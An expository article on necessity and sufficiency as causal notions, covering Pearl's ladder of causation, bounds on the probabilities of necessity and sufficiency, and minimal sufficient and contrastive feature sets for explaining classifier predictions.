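# Necessity and sufficiency as causal notions for explanations and learned representations

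## Causes, counterfactuals and what is being explained

A cause is necessary for an effect if the effect would not have occurred without it. It is sufficient if putting it in place would have produced the effect. The distinction goes back to John Stuart Mill in 1843, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call necessity and sufficiency the two faces of causation. Both notions rest on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in the same case had something been different. Computer scientists have had a mathematics for such statements since the 1990s, and machine learning researchers now use it to explain what a trained model does and to train models to rely on the parts of their data that determine the answer.

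Most of the models in question are classifiers, programs that take an input and return a label, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or "camel" for a photograph. The input consists of features, such as the applicant's income and savings or the brightness of each pixel. Engineers seldom write the classifier's rule by hand. They fit it to labelled examples, and the resulting rule may contain millions of numbers with no evident meaning. An explanation of one prediction is an account of which features of the input were responsible for the output. A representation Z = f(X) is a shorter description of the input X, perhaps fifty numbers in place of a million pixels, from which a simpler rule can predict the label.

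Explanations need to consider both necessity and sufficiency, as two examples in Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* show. In the first, a gunman shoots and kills someone from 1,000 metres away. Shots from that distance nearly always miss, so an explanation based only on sufficiency would leave out the shot, even though the victim would be alive without it. In the second, an explanation of a house fire based only on necessity would include the oxygen in the room, because there would have been no fire without it.

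### Seeing, doing and imagining

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of random noise from outside the model. Each equation stands for a separate mechanism, one that goes on working when somebody interferes with the others. Here is a small model, adapted from Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*. A machine tosses a fair coin, U. On heads (U = 1) it lets oxygen into a sealed chamber and strikes a match there; on tails (U = 0) it does neither. A fire needs both. With O for oxygen, M for match and F for fire, each equal to 1 or 0, the equations are:

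O = U

M = U

F = O × M

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the example, do(M = 1) means that someone strikes the match by hand whatever the coin shows. This replaces the equation M = U with M = 1, but the coin still determines whether oxygen is present.

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened differently in a case that has already happened. The machine struck no match and there was no fire; would there have been a fire if someone had struck the match? Pearl's procedure has three steps. The first is to infer the noise from the evidence (no match was struck, so the coin fell tails), the second is to intervene by setting M = 1, and the third is to solve the altered equations using the inferred noise. Because the coin fell tails, the chamber held no oxygen, so striking the match would not have started a fire.

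Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). In the chamber example, the questions at all three levels concern a struck match and a fire, but they have different answers.

| Level | Question | Reasoning | Probability of fire |
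|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The machine has struck the match. How likely is a fire? | The coin fell heads, so there is oxygen | P(F = 1 given M = 1) = 1 |
| Intervention | Someone strikes the match by hand. How likely is a fire? | Oxygen is present on half of all tosses | P(F = 1 given do(M = 1)) = 1/2 |
| Counterfactual | There was no match and no fire. Would striking the match have produced a fire? | The coin fell tails, so there was no oxygen | 0 |

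Anyone who has the equations can answer questions at every level. Without them, even plentiful evidence from one level may leave a question at a higher level open. A betting game from Pearl shows this for experiments. A player guesses the fall of a fair coin and wins a dollar if the guess is right. Experimenters who assign the guesses at random will find a 50 per cent chance of winning whichever guess they assign. They would find the same if a crooked bookmaker ignored the guess and paid out whenever the coin fell heads. But a player who has just won the honest game would have lost with the other guess, while a player who has just won with the crooked bookmaker would still have won. So two mechanisms can produce the same results in every experiment on guesses and winnings and still differ in what would have happened had the guess been different.

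The same limit applies beyond coins. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all structural causal models, in a technical sense of "almost all", data from a lower level do not settle every question at a higher one. To answer the remaining questions from lower-level data, a researcher has to add assumptions about the mechanisms.

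### Why logic misleads about causes

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are also terms of logic, but their logical meanings are a poor guide to their causal ones. In logic, x is sufficient for y when "if x, then y" holds, and x is necessary for y when "if y, then x" holds. So whenever x is necessary for y, y is sufficient for x.

The logical rule that B is sufficient for A whenever A is necessary for B does not hold for causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door that I can open without force only by using my key. Using the key is therefore necessary for opening the door, and by the logical rule, opening the door is sufficient for using the key. The inference is fine, since an open door is good evidence that the key was used, but opening the door does not cause the key to be used. In a structural causal model with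 the equation D = K (the door opens if someone turns the key), the probability of K = 1 given D = 1 is 1. The intervention do(D = 1), such as forcing the door with a crowbar, removes that equation and leaves K unchanged. The encyclopedia distinguishes a "reason for thinking" that something is so from a "reason why" it is so.

Gomes (2009) dissents in *Are Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Converse Relations?*, concluding that the two kinds of condition are always converses when adequately interpreted. For causal conditions, Gomes stresses the difference between sufficient-cause and necessary-cause conditionals. This dispute is about conditions and the word "if". Whichever view is right, turning the key can be a necessary cause of the door's opening without the opening causing the key to turn.

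Causal necessity and causal sufficiency are also independent of each other, as two small classifiers show. Each takes two features, x₁ and x₂, which are either present (1) or absent (0). The OR classifier outputs 1 if at least one feature is present, and the AND classifier outputs 1 only if both are.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | OR output | AND output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
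| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

At the input (1, 1), the OR and AND classifiers both output 1. x₁ is necessary for that output if removing it, with x₂ left in place, changes the output to 0. This makes x₁ necessary for the AND classifier but not for the OR classifier, which still outputs 1. x₁ is sufficient by itself if adding it when both features are absent changes the output from 0 to 1, which happens only with OR. By symmetry, the same results hold for x₂.

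The qualification "alone" matters, because adding x₁ to the input (0, 1) does switch the AND classifier to 1. Pearl defines a sufficient cause in a single case as one that is absent, along with its effect, and would produce the effect if introduced. By this definition x₁ is a sufficient cause in the AND classifier at (0, 1) but not at (0, 0), and how sufficient it is in general depends on how often x₂ is present. Pearl uses this to explain why people usually blame a fire on the match and not on the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Rooms nearly always contain oxygen, so striking a match would nearly always start a fire, but a room short of oxygen seldom contains a lit match, so adding oxygen seldom would. The probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS), and the joint probability of both (PNS), average these single-case judgments over many cases.

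Pearl admits that the definition has a strange consequence. When cause and effect are both already present, as at (1, 1), nothing can count as a sufficient cause, because "producing" an effect means bringing it about from its absence. To judge sufficiency, one has to imagine a different case in which neither has happened yet.

### Two philosophers on the same patterns

Philosophers studied patterns of this kind well before there were classifiers to explain. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts from investigators who report that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. It was not sufficient either, since it could start the fire only with flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie proposes that a cause is typically an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition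 which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or an inus condition. In symbols, the fire occurs exactly when (A and X) or Y, which puts the AND pattern inside the OR pattern. Here A is the short circuit, X is whatever else had to accompany it, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could start.

On Mackie's analysis, someone who says that A caused the fire usually also implies that A and X were present and Y was absent. The requirement that Y be absent fails for the OR classifier at (1, 1), because both features are present and either one alone is enough to produce the output.

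Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, doubted that causation could be analysed through laws and jointly sufficient conditions. A set of conditions that guarantees an event, given the laws of nature, may include one of the event's own effects, a by-product of its real cause, or a potential cause that something else pre-empted. The first problem is the same one that arises in the key and door example. Lewis turned instead to David Hume's second definition of a cause, as something without which the effect would not have existed. An event e depends causally on an event c if e would not have occurred if c had not occurred, and c is a cause of e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e. To evaluate what would have happened if c had not occurred, Lewis considered the possible worlds without c that are most similar to the actual world.

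Lewis's account makes necessity into a theory of causation, and Pearl raises two difficulties for it. The first is that it leaves open which similarities between worlds should count. A structural causal model avoids this question because an intervention specifies what changes, replacing one equation and keeping the rest. The second difficulty is the OR pattern. If two switches are on and either alone would light the bulb, the light doesn't depend on either switch, and no chain of dependences connects either switch to the light, yet most people would say that both contributed.

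Pearl then alters the circuit so that switch 1, when on, also disconnects switch 2. The table of inputs and outputs is still the OR table, but when both switches are on, people now name switch 1 as the actual cause. Definitions of necessity and sufficiency that use only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two circuits, because the difference is in the internal wiring.

### The model and the world

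An explanation can concern the causes of a model's output or the causes of a label in the world, and these can be entirely different. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show a camel. A person labels each photograph by the animal alone, so the label equals x₁, which is 1 when the animal has the shape of a camel. A second variable, x₂, is 1 when the background is sand, as it is in 95 per cent of the camel photographs and 5 per cent of the others. Training could well produce a classifier whose output equals x₂, and it would be right 95 per cent of the time.

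Sand is both necessary and sufficient for the classifier to output "camel". Painting sand into any photograph makes the output "camel" with probability 1. But sand is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label "camel". Among photographs with sand, 95 per cent carry that label, but if an editor had inserted sand behind every animal before labelling began, the share would be 50 per cent, the same as in the whole collection. The sand therefore explains the classifier's behaviour, but not what makes a picture a picture of a camel.

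Explaining a classifier's output also requires different evidence from explaining the label it predicts. As Bareinboim and colleagues remark, someone who has the mechanisms can find causal facts by simulating them. A trained classifier is such a mechanism, so anyone able to run it can change a feature, run it again and see whether the output changes. The mechanisms behind a label are rarely available to simulate, so a claim about why borrowers default, or why a patient has a disease, rests on assumptions, for instance that no hidden factor influences both the supposed cause and the effect.

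Testing a counterfactual by running the model still requires choices about how to make the change. Removing the sand from an image means replacing it with something, and the result may depend on whether the replacement is grass or a grey rectangle. It also matters whether the change is made to the input or to the world it describes. Raising the income entry in a loan application leaves the savings entry unchanged, but raising the applicant's actual income for a year would probably raise their savings too. The effect on the bank's decision would then depend partly on how people save.

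The three levels also apply inside a model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a language model that refuses some requests. If its activations (the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer) predict refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded from them. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect on refusal under the test conditions, though they may not be the only mechanism. The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered.

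Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because rerunning the prompt with edited activations and the same weights and random draws computes the counterfactual directly. In their own example, one can conclude that the edit would have caused refusal on that run, but not that it would do so on other prompts.

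Some of these terms have other meanings in statistics and machine learning. Statisticians call a summary of data "sufficient" when it keeps all the information the data hold about some quantity, whereas a sufficient cause is one that would produce its effect. In machine learning, a "counterfactual explanation" often means only a nearby input with a different output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that its classifier would have approved the loan at an income of £32,000. This is a fact about the classifier and doesn't show whether the applicant would repay the loan at that income.

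## The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a college runs a revision course before an exam. Of the students who took the course and passed, some would have failed without it and others would have passed anyway. Nobody can tell from one student's record which group the student belongs to, but each group still has a definite size. In 1999 Pearl expressed questions about the sizes of such groups as three probabilities, and a year later Jin Tian and Pearl worked out how far data can determine them.

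Let X be 1 if a student takes the course and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. As shorthand, x and x′ stand for X = 1 and X = 0, and y and y′ stand for Y = 1 and Y = 0. Each student also has two potential results: Y₁, the result under do(X = 1), and Y₀, the result under do(X = 0). The actual result is Y₁ for a student who took the course and Y₀ for one who didn't. The three probabilities are:

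- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | x, y). Given that a student took the course and passed, this is the probability that they would have failed without it.
- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | x′, y′). Given that a student skipped the course and failed, this is the probability that they would have passed with it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0). This is the probability that a student, whatever they actually did, would pass with the course and fail without it.

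PN matters most in lawsuits, where the exposure and the injury have both happened and the claimant has to show that the injury would not have occurred but for the exposure. PS matters to a health official who wants to know how many healthy people a new exposure would make ill. (An explanation method called LENS uses the words "sufficiency" and "necessity" for P(output | factor) and P(factor | output), which involve no counterfactuals and generally differ from PS and PN.)

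PN can be 0 even when PS is 1. In an example of Pearl's, a court orders an execution with probability 1/2. If it does, two riflemen who never miss both shoot the prisoner, and if it doesn't, neither shoots. The PN of the first rifleman's shot is 0 because, when both men shoot, the second man's bullet would have killed the prisoner anyway. The PS of the same shot is 1 because the prisoner would have died if the first man had fired without an order.

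A short derivation connects the three quantities. PNS counts the students with Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, and each of them either took the course or didn't. Those who took it got the result Y₁, so they passed. They are the students with x, y and Y₀ = 0, and their share of all students is P(x, y) × PN. Those who skipped it got the result Y₀, so they failed, and their share is P(x′, y′) × PS. Adding the two groups gives

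PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS

For the firing squad, this is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. When there is no order, and only then, the prisoner's life depends on whether the first rifleman shoots.

Pearl also proved that PN and PS are sensitive to different changes. PN is low when the effect can come about in other ways, and PS is low when something can stop the cause from producing the effect. Suppose the college loses one exam script in ten at random and fails those students. PN stays the same, because it concerns only students who passed, and none of them lost a script. PS falls, because even a student the course has taught well may now fail. Suppose instead that the college passes one student in ten at random. PS stays the same, because it concerns only students who failed, but PN falls, because some students who passed would have passed by luck without the course.

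### What a randomised trial leaves open

Suppose the college assigns places on the course by lottery, and 80 per cent pass with the course and 30 per cent without it. A large enough trial would show that P(y | do(x)) = 0.8 and P(y | do(x′)) = 0.3. It wouldn't determine PNS, which depends on the joint distribution of Y₁ and Y₀. No student sits the exam both with and without the course, so the trial reveals only one of these outcomes for each student. The table shows two colleges, with 100 students each, that would get identical trial results.

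| Type of student | With the course | Without it | First college | Second college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | pass | fail | 50 | 70 |
| Passes anyway | pass | pass | 30 | 10 |
| Harmed | fail | pass | 0 | 20 |
| Fails anyway | fail | fail | 20 | 0 |

The harmed students might learn better alone and lose study time to the course. PNS is the share of students the course helps, so it is 0.5 at the first college and 0.7 at the second.

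No college with these trial results could lie outside that range. The pass rate with the course is the share helped plus the share who pass anyway, and the pass rate without it is the share harmed plus the share who pass anyway. Subtracting one from the other shows that the share helped is 0.5 plus the share harmed. The share harmed is at least 0, and it is at most 0.2, since only 20 per cent fail with the course. In general,

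max[0, P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′))] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y | do(x)), P(y′ | do(x′))]

which here gives 0.5 ≤ PNS ≤ 0.7. Tian and Pearl found bounds of this kind by linear programming, searching all the mixtures of types that fit the data for those with the smallest and largest values. Their bounds are therefore sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. Since the lower bound needs no counterfactual data, it can also serve as a training target for models, as in Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution*.

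Getting from PNS to PN and PS requires knowing how the students who take the course compare with those who don't. The usual assumption is exogeneity, which means nothing confounds the cause with the effect, so P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)) and P(y | x′) = P(y | do(x′)). The lottery guarantees this in the trial. Exogeneity would fail if students chose whether to take the course and the stronger ones signed up.

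Under the lottery, between 50 and 70 per cent of the students on the course are of the helped type, and 80 per cent pass. All the helped students on the course pass, so PN = PNS / P(y | x), which lies between 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Of the students without a place, 70 per cent fail, so PS = PNS / P(y′ | x′), which lies between 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714 and 0.7/0.7 = 1.

These two divisions strictly need a stronger form of exogeneity, in which Y₁ and Y₀ are jointly independent of X, which makes the helped students equally common in both groups. A lottery also ensures this. Tian and Pearl showed that the bounds on PN and PS are the same under the weaker form.

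### Assuming that the cause never prevents the effect

The number of harmed students would settle everything the trial leaves open. Monotonicity is the assumption that the cause never prevents the effect in any individual case, so no student has Y₁ = 0 and Y₀ = 1. All three quantities then take the lowest values in their ranges, which equal measures that epidemiologists already used.

| Quantity | Range under exogeneity | Value with monotonicity added | Name in epidemiology |
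|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | risk difference |
| PN | 0.625 to 0.875 | (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.625 | excess risk ratio |
| PS | 0.714 to 1 | (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.714 | relative difference |

Pearl applies these formulas to leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah who were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. There were 30 deaths among 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 among 59,026 with low exposure. If both assumptions hold, PN is about 0.375 and PS about 0.00016. So roughly three in eight of the highly exposed children who died of leukaemia would have survived without the high exposure. Among the children with low exposure who survived, high exposure would have killed fewer than two in 10,000.

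Both assumptions are open to doubt here. Altitude may have affected both a child's exposure to fallout and their exposure to cosmic rays, which would violate exogeneity. Monotonicity would fail if radiation benefits some people, and the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland pointed out that it conceivably might, since doctors use it to treat cancer. Without monotonicity, the Utah figures are consistent with any PN from 0.375 to 1, and the upper bound is uninformative for rare effects like this one.

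The lower bound, which has been useful in court, equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, P(y | x) / P(y | x′). Courts have often held a defendant responsible only if the relative risk exceeds 2, which implies that PN exceeds 0.5 if there is no confounding. But PN can also exceed 0.5 when the relative risk is below 2. In Utah the relative risk was 1.6 and PN could still be as high as 1, so the courts' rule favours defendants.

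The statisticians Freedman and Stark object to using group figures in this way, because a claimant has characteristics that the group figures ignore. Tian and Pearl reply that PN would always be 0 or 1 if it took account of every relevant detail about the claimant. They interpret "more probable than not" as requiring a probability based on the most specific features of the claimant for which reliable data exist. That seems a fair reading of the legal standard, though it means that a claimant's PN can change when somebody collects better data.

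Monotonicity excludes some ordinary mechanisms. In Pearl's betting game, changing the guess from tails to heads turns some losses into wins and some wins into losses. The chance of winning is 1/2 with either guess, so the monotonicity formula gives PNS = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. This is correct if a crooked bookmaker ignores the guess, but in the honest game PNS is 1/2, and both PN and PS are 1. Pearl notes that the weaker assumption that the cause raises every individual's chance of the effect does not change the bounds.

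Data can show that monotonicity is false. If the course harms nobody, then putting every student on it cannot lower the pass rate below the rate when students choose for themselves, and abolishing it cannot raise the pass rate. Monotonicity therefore requires

P(y | do(x)) ≥ P(y) ≥ P(y | do(x′))

where P(y) is the pass rate when students choose. For the college, P(y) has to lie between 0.3 and 0.8. If 85 per cent passed in a year of free choice, then either the course harms at least 5 per cent of students or the students in the trial were not typical of the college.

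Passing this test does not confirm monotonicity, since a mixture of types that includes harmed students will usually fit the same data. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as when nobody passes without the course and so it has nobody to harm. In other cases, the argument for monotonicity has to come from knowledge of how the cause works.

### Combining a trial with a survey

Combining a trial with a survey of what people do when left to choose can bound PN and PS, even without exogeneity or monotonicity. The survey alone cannot bound either probability, and neither can the trial alone if the question is about people who chose for themselves.

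Suppose that in the year after the trial half the students sign up for the course, and 90 per cent of them pass, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. A student of the harmed type must have either taken the course and failed or skipped it and passed. Each of these groups is 5 per cent of the college, so at most 10 per cent of students are of the harmed type, and the upper bound on PNS drops from 0.7 to 0.6.

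For PN, the bounds of Tian and Pearl are

[P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y) ≤ PN ≤ [P(y′ | do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y)

with anything below 0 read as 0 and anything above 1 read as 1. The top of the left-hand fraction is the fall in the pass rate if the college abolished the course, which is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Only students who took the course could be affected, and 45 per cent of the college took it and passed, so PN is at least 0.2/0.45 = 0.444. The right-hand side gives (0.7 − 0.45)/0.45 = 0.556. Similar formulas put PS between 0.667 and 0.778. The whole range for PN is below the 0.625 that was the minimum under the lottery. This makes sense if the stronger students signed up, since many of them would have passed anyway.

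Tian and Pearl illustrate the same point with an invented lawsuit. Mr A died after choosing to take a painkiller, and the manufacturer cites a trial in which the drug hardly raised the death rate. The claimant produces a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug.

| Outcome | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Survey, chose the drug | Survey, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
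| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The excess risk ratio from the trial alone is (16 − 14)/16 = 0.125, which would favour the manufacturer. But the trial also shows that 14 patients in every 1,000 would die without the drug. In the survey, 28 of the 2,000 patients avoided the drug and died, which is again 14 in 1,000. Sampling error aside, those patients account for everyone who would die without the drug, so the two users who died would both have lived without it, and PN is exactly 1. The figures are contrived, and the reasoning requires both samples to come from the same population. Still, the example shows that a sound trial can be very misleading when its overall result is applied to a particular group, here the patients who chose the drug and died.

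Sufficiency matters to Mr B, who has survived without the drug and is thinking of starting it. His risk of dying if he takes it is PS. From the combined data in the same table, PS is between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent, and it is 0.2 per cent if the drug never prevents a death. The death rates among users, 0.2 per cent in the survey and 1.6 per cent in the trial, do not measure his risk, because neither group consists of people who have already survived without the drug. Using PS to guide his decision assumes that his susceptibility to the drug has not changed since he fell ill.

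Measuring other characteristics of the subjects can also narrow the bounds, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half the college's students had good grades beforehand, and that in the trial all of these passed with the course and half passed without it. The other students had pass rates of 60 per cent with the course and 10 per cent without it, so the overall rates are still 80 and 30 per cent. PNS must be 0.5 in the first group and between 0.5 and 0.6 in the second, which puts it between 0.5 and 0.55 for the whole college. More recently, *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for causes and effects with more than two values, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds when researchers know only part of the causal structure.

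### Assuming independence instead

A different assumption can give single values instead of bounds. In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) use models that have a table of probabilities for each variable, given its direct causes, instead of the equation in a structural causal model. A table for the exam might give a 0.8 chance of passing with the course and 0.3 without it, but this doesn't determine how likely it is that the same student would pass in both cases. Galhotra and Halpern assume that the two results are independent once all the direct causes are fixed, as if each came from a separate draw. They also assume that the tables for different variables are independent of each other.

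If the course is the only direct cause of passing, PN is the chance of failing without the course, 0.7. PS is the chance of passing with it, 0.8, and PNS is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. All three are inside the ranges that exogeneity allows. However, they are incompatible with monotonicity, because independence implies that the course harms 6 per cent of students (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

When the effect has other direct causes, the formula for PN averages over their possible combinations of values, c:

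PN = Σ P(c | x, y) × P(y′ | x′, c)

Every term is an ordinary conditional probability, so it can be estimated from observational data without an experiment. However, the data must include all the direct causes of the effect. In the betting game, if the guess is the only recorded cause, the method gives a winning guess a PN of 1/2, while the true value is 1 in the honest game and 0 with the crooked bookmaker. If the data also include how the coin fell, the formula gives the right answer in both cases.

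Galhotra and Halpern acknowledge that independence is not always appropriate, since a hidden factor may affect the result under both settings of the cause. The exam is probably such a case, because a student's memory and diligence affect the result with or without the course, and no college records them fully. The calculation also grows quickly, because each extra yes-or-no cause doubles the number of combinations. Twenty causes give more than a million combinations, and the data must contain examples of every one that matters.

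### When the mechanism is a classifier

All these cases are difficult because we can observe only one of Y₁ and Y₀. If Y is the output of a deterministic classifier, we can observe both by running the classifier with and without the feature. Pearl's remark that PN becomes 0 or 1 when every detail is known then applies to each input. We can compute PN, PS and PNS for a collection of inputs by counting, without assuming exogeneity or monotonicity.

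Take the AND and OR classifiers again, and suppose that the four possible inputs are equally common.

| Classifier | PN of x₁ | PS of x₁ | PNS of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

With AND, removing x₁ always changes an output of 1 to 0, but adding x₁ changes an output of 0 to 1 only if x₂ is present, which is true of half the inputs that lack x₁. With OR, adding x₁ always changes an output of 0 to 1, but removing it changes an output of 1 to 0 only if x₂ is absent, which is true of half the inputs that contain x₁. PNS is the same for both classifiers, so it cannot distinguish a feature that is always necessary from one that is always sufficient.

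None of this applies to the true label that the classifier is meant to predict. As in the exam and painkiller examples, we see only one outcome per person, so we cannot observe whether a higher income would have changed a borrower's repayments.

For the classifier's own output, the choice of replacement values remains open. A binary feature has only one alternative value, but income has many. Suppose a classifier approves every applicant who earns at least £30,000, and one applicant earns £40,000. Pearl's definition of a necessary cause in a single case requires the effect to disappear under every alternative value. By that standard, the income of £40,000 was not necessary, because the applicant would also have been approved at £35,000.

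One can instead draw the replacement at random from a reference distribution, a chosen population of possible values, and report how often the output changes. If the distribution is the incomes of the whole town, and 60 per cent of residents earn less than £30,000, the PN of the applicant's income is 0.6. If it is the incomes of the bank's existing customers, of whom 20 per cent earn less than that, PN is 0.2, even though the classifier and the applicant are the same. An applicant who wants to know whether they would have been refused the loan if they had a worse-paid job should draw from the salaries of the jobs they might have taken.

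## Feature sets that fix or flip a single prediction

PN, PS and PNS average over many cases, but a loan applicant usually wants to know about one decision. The question then is which features, taken together, settled it. Suppose a bank's classifier approves anyone who has both a steady job (x₁) and savings (x₂), and also anyone who has a guarantor (x₃). With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the rule is

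f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃

An applicant with all three features, at the input (1, 1, 1), gets the loan. No feature was necessary by itself, because the bank would have approved the loan with any one of them missing. Groups of features tell the applicant more, and two kinds matter:

- A minimal sufficient set is a group of features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take, and that would fail to do so if it lost any member.
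- A minimal contrastive set is a group of features that someone could change to flip the output while leaving the others as they are, when changing only part of the group would not be enough.

For this applicant, the minimal sufficient sets are {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}, because the bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or has both a job and savings. The minimal contrastive sets are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}, since the bank would refuse the applicant if they lost the guarantor and either the job or the savings. A set can be minimal without having the fewest members. The set {x₁, x₂} is minimal, although {x₃} is smaller, because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone fixes the output.

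Sufficiency in this sense applies to an applicant who already has the features and the loan, whereas Pearl's sufficiency applies when the cause is initially absent. A sufficient set still has a PS of 1 in any population, because it produces the output in every possible case.

### How the two kinds of set determine each other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that either list of sets determines the other. A hitting set of a list shares at least one member with every set on the list. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. In the loan example, the contrastive sets are {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}. A hitting set of these must contain x₃ and either x₁ or x₂, so the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. A hitting set of those two must contain either x₃ or both x₁ and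 x₂, which gives the contrastive sets again.

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive set, changing only features outside the sufficient set could flip the output, which contradicts the definition of sufficiency. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every contrastive set, then no contrastive set lies wholly outside it, so changing the outside features cannot flip the output and the set is sufficient.

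The theorem can reveal a missed sufficient set, as it does in Ignatiev and colleagues' own worked example. A decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" for all long items and for short follow-ups to an earlier thread by unknown authors. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, it predicts "read". Ignatiev and colleagues inspected the tree and reported {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient set for this prediction. But the minimal contrastive sets are {length} and {thread, author}, so by the theorem {short, known author} must also be sufficient. It is, because the tree predicts "read" for every short item by a known author.

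It also follows that if a contrastive set contains only one feature, that feature appears in every sufficient set. Such features can reveal flaws in a classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell genuine handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes, and it classified 80 per cent of new images correctly. Changing a single pixel near the edge of an image of a genuine handwritten 6 was often enough to make the classifier label it fake. The image generator tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier relied on them.

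### Actual causes

Both kinds of set depend only on inputs and outputs, so neither can separate Pearl's two light circuits, in one of which switch 1 disconnects switch 2. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation can, because it uses the structural equations. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In this modified version, X = x, where X is one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

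1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if X had taken some other values while a chosen set of other variables, W, stayed at their actual values. W may be empty.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

When W is empty, condition 2 is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have occurred without the cause. Other choices of W deal with pre-emption. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. But Billy's rock does not in fact hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws, and holding other facts fixed doesn't change that. The light circuit works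 the same way, with switch 1 in the place of Suzy's throw.

Halpern added the requirement that W keep its actual values. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. This rule has the same form as the loan formula. A loaded the gun, B did not shoot, and C did, so the input is (1, 0, 1). The 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause of death because it allowed one to imagine that B shot and C did not, in which case the death would have depended on A's loading. The modified definition doesn't allow this, so only C's shot is a cause.

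When both features of an OR classifier are present, the pair is the cause under the modified definition, and each feature is "part of a cause". Halpern suggests that when people speak of causes, they often mean parts of causes. He also says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. The modified definition still gives a strange answer in one of his examples. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. With the poison held fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of survival, although the victim would have been in no danger without it. Halpern's remedy is to discount imagined situations that are much less normal than the actual one, such as the assassin adding poison with no antidote present, but this requires a judgment about what is normal that is not contained in the equations.

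### When one feature affects another

If no input affects any other, changing X leaves the rest at their actual values, so holding W fixed makes no difference. The three conditions then reduce to the definition of a minimal contrastive set, and the actual causes of the loan approval are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) proves that several definitions of counterfactual dependence coincide under this assumption, as do several definitions of sufficiency.

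The assumption holds for the entries on an application form, but seldom for the applicant's actual circumstances. Suppose the guarantor is the applicant's employer, which backs the loans of all its staff and nobody else's, so that x₃ = x₁. Losing the job would then mean losing the guarantor, and the bank would refuse the loan. The job alone is therefore an actual cause, and {x₁, x₃} no longer is, because it is not minimal. {x₂, x₃} is still an actual cause. The job alone also becomes sufficient in a weaker sense, because it brings the guarantor only as long as nobody interferes with the employer's guarantee.

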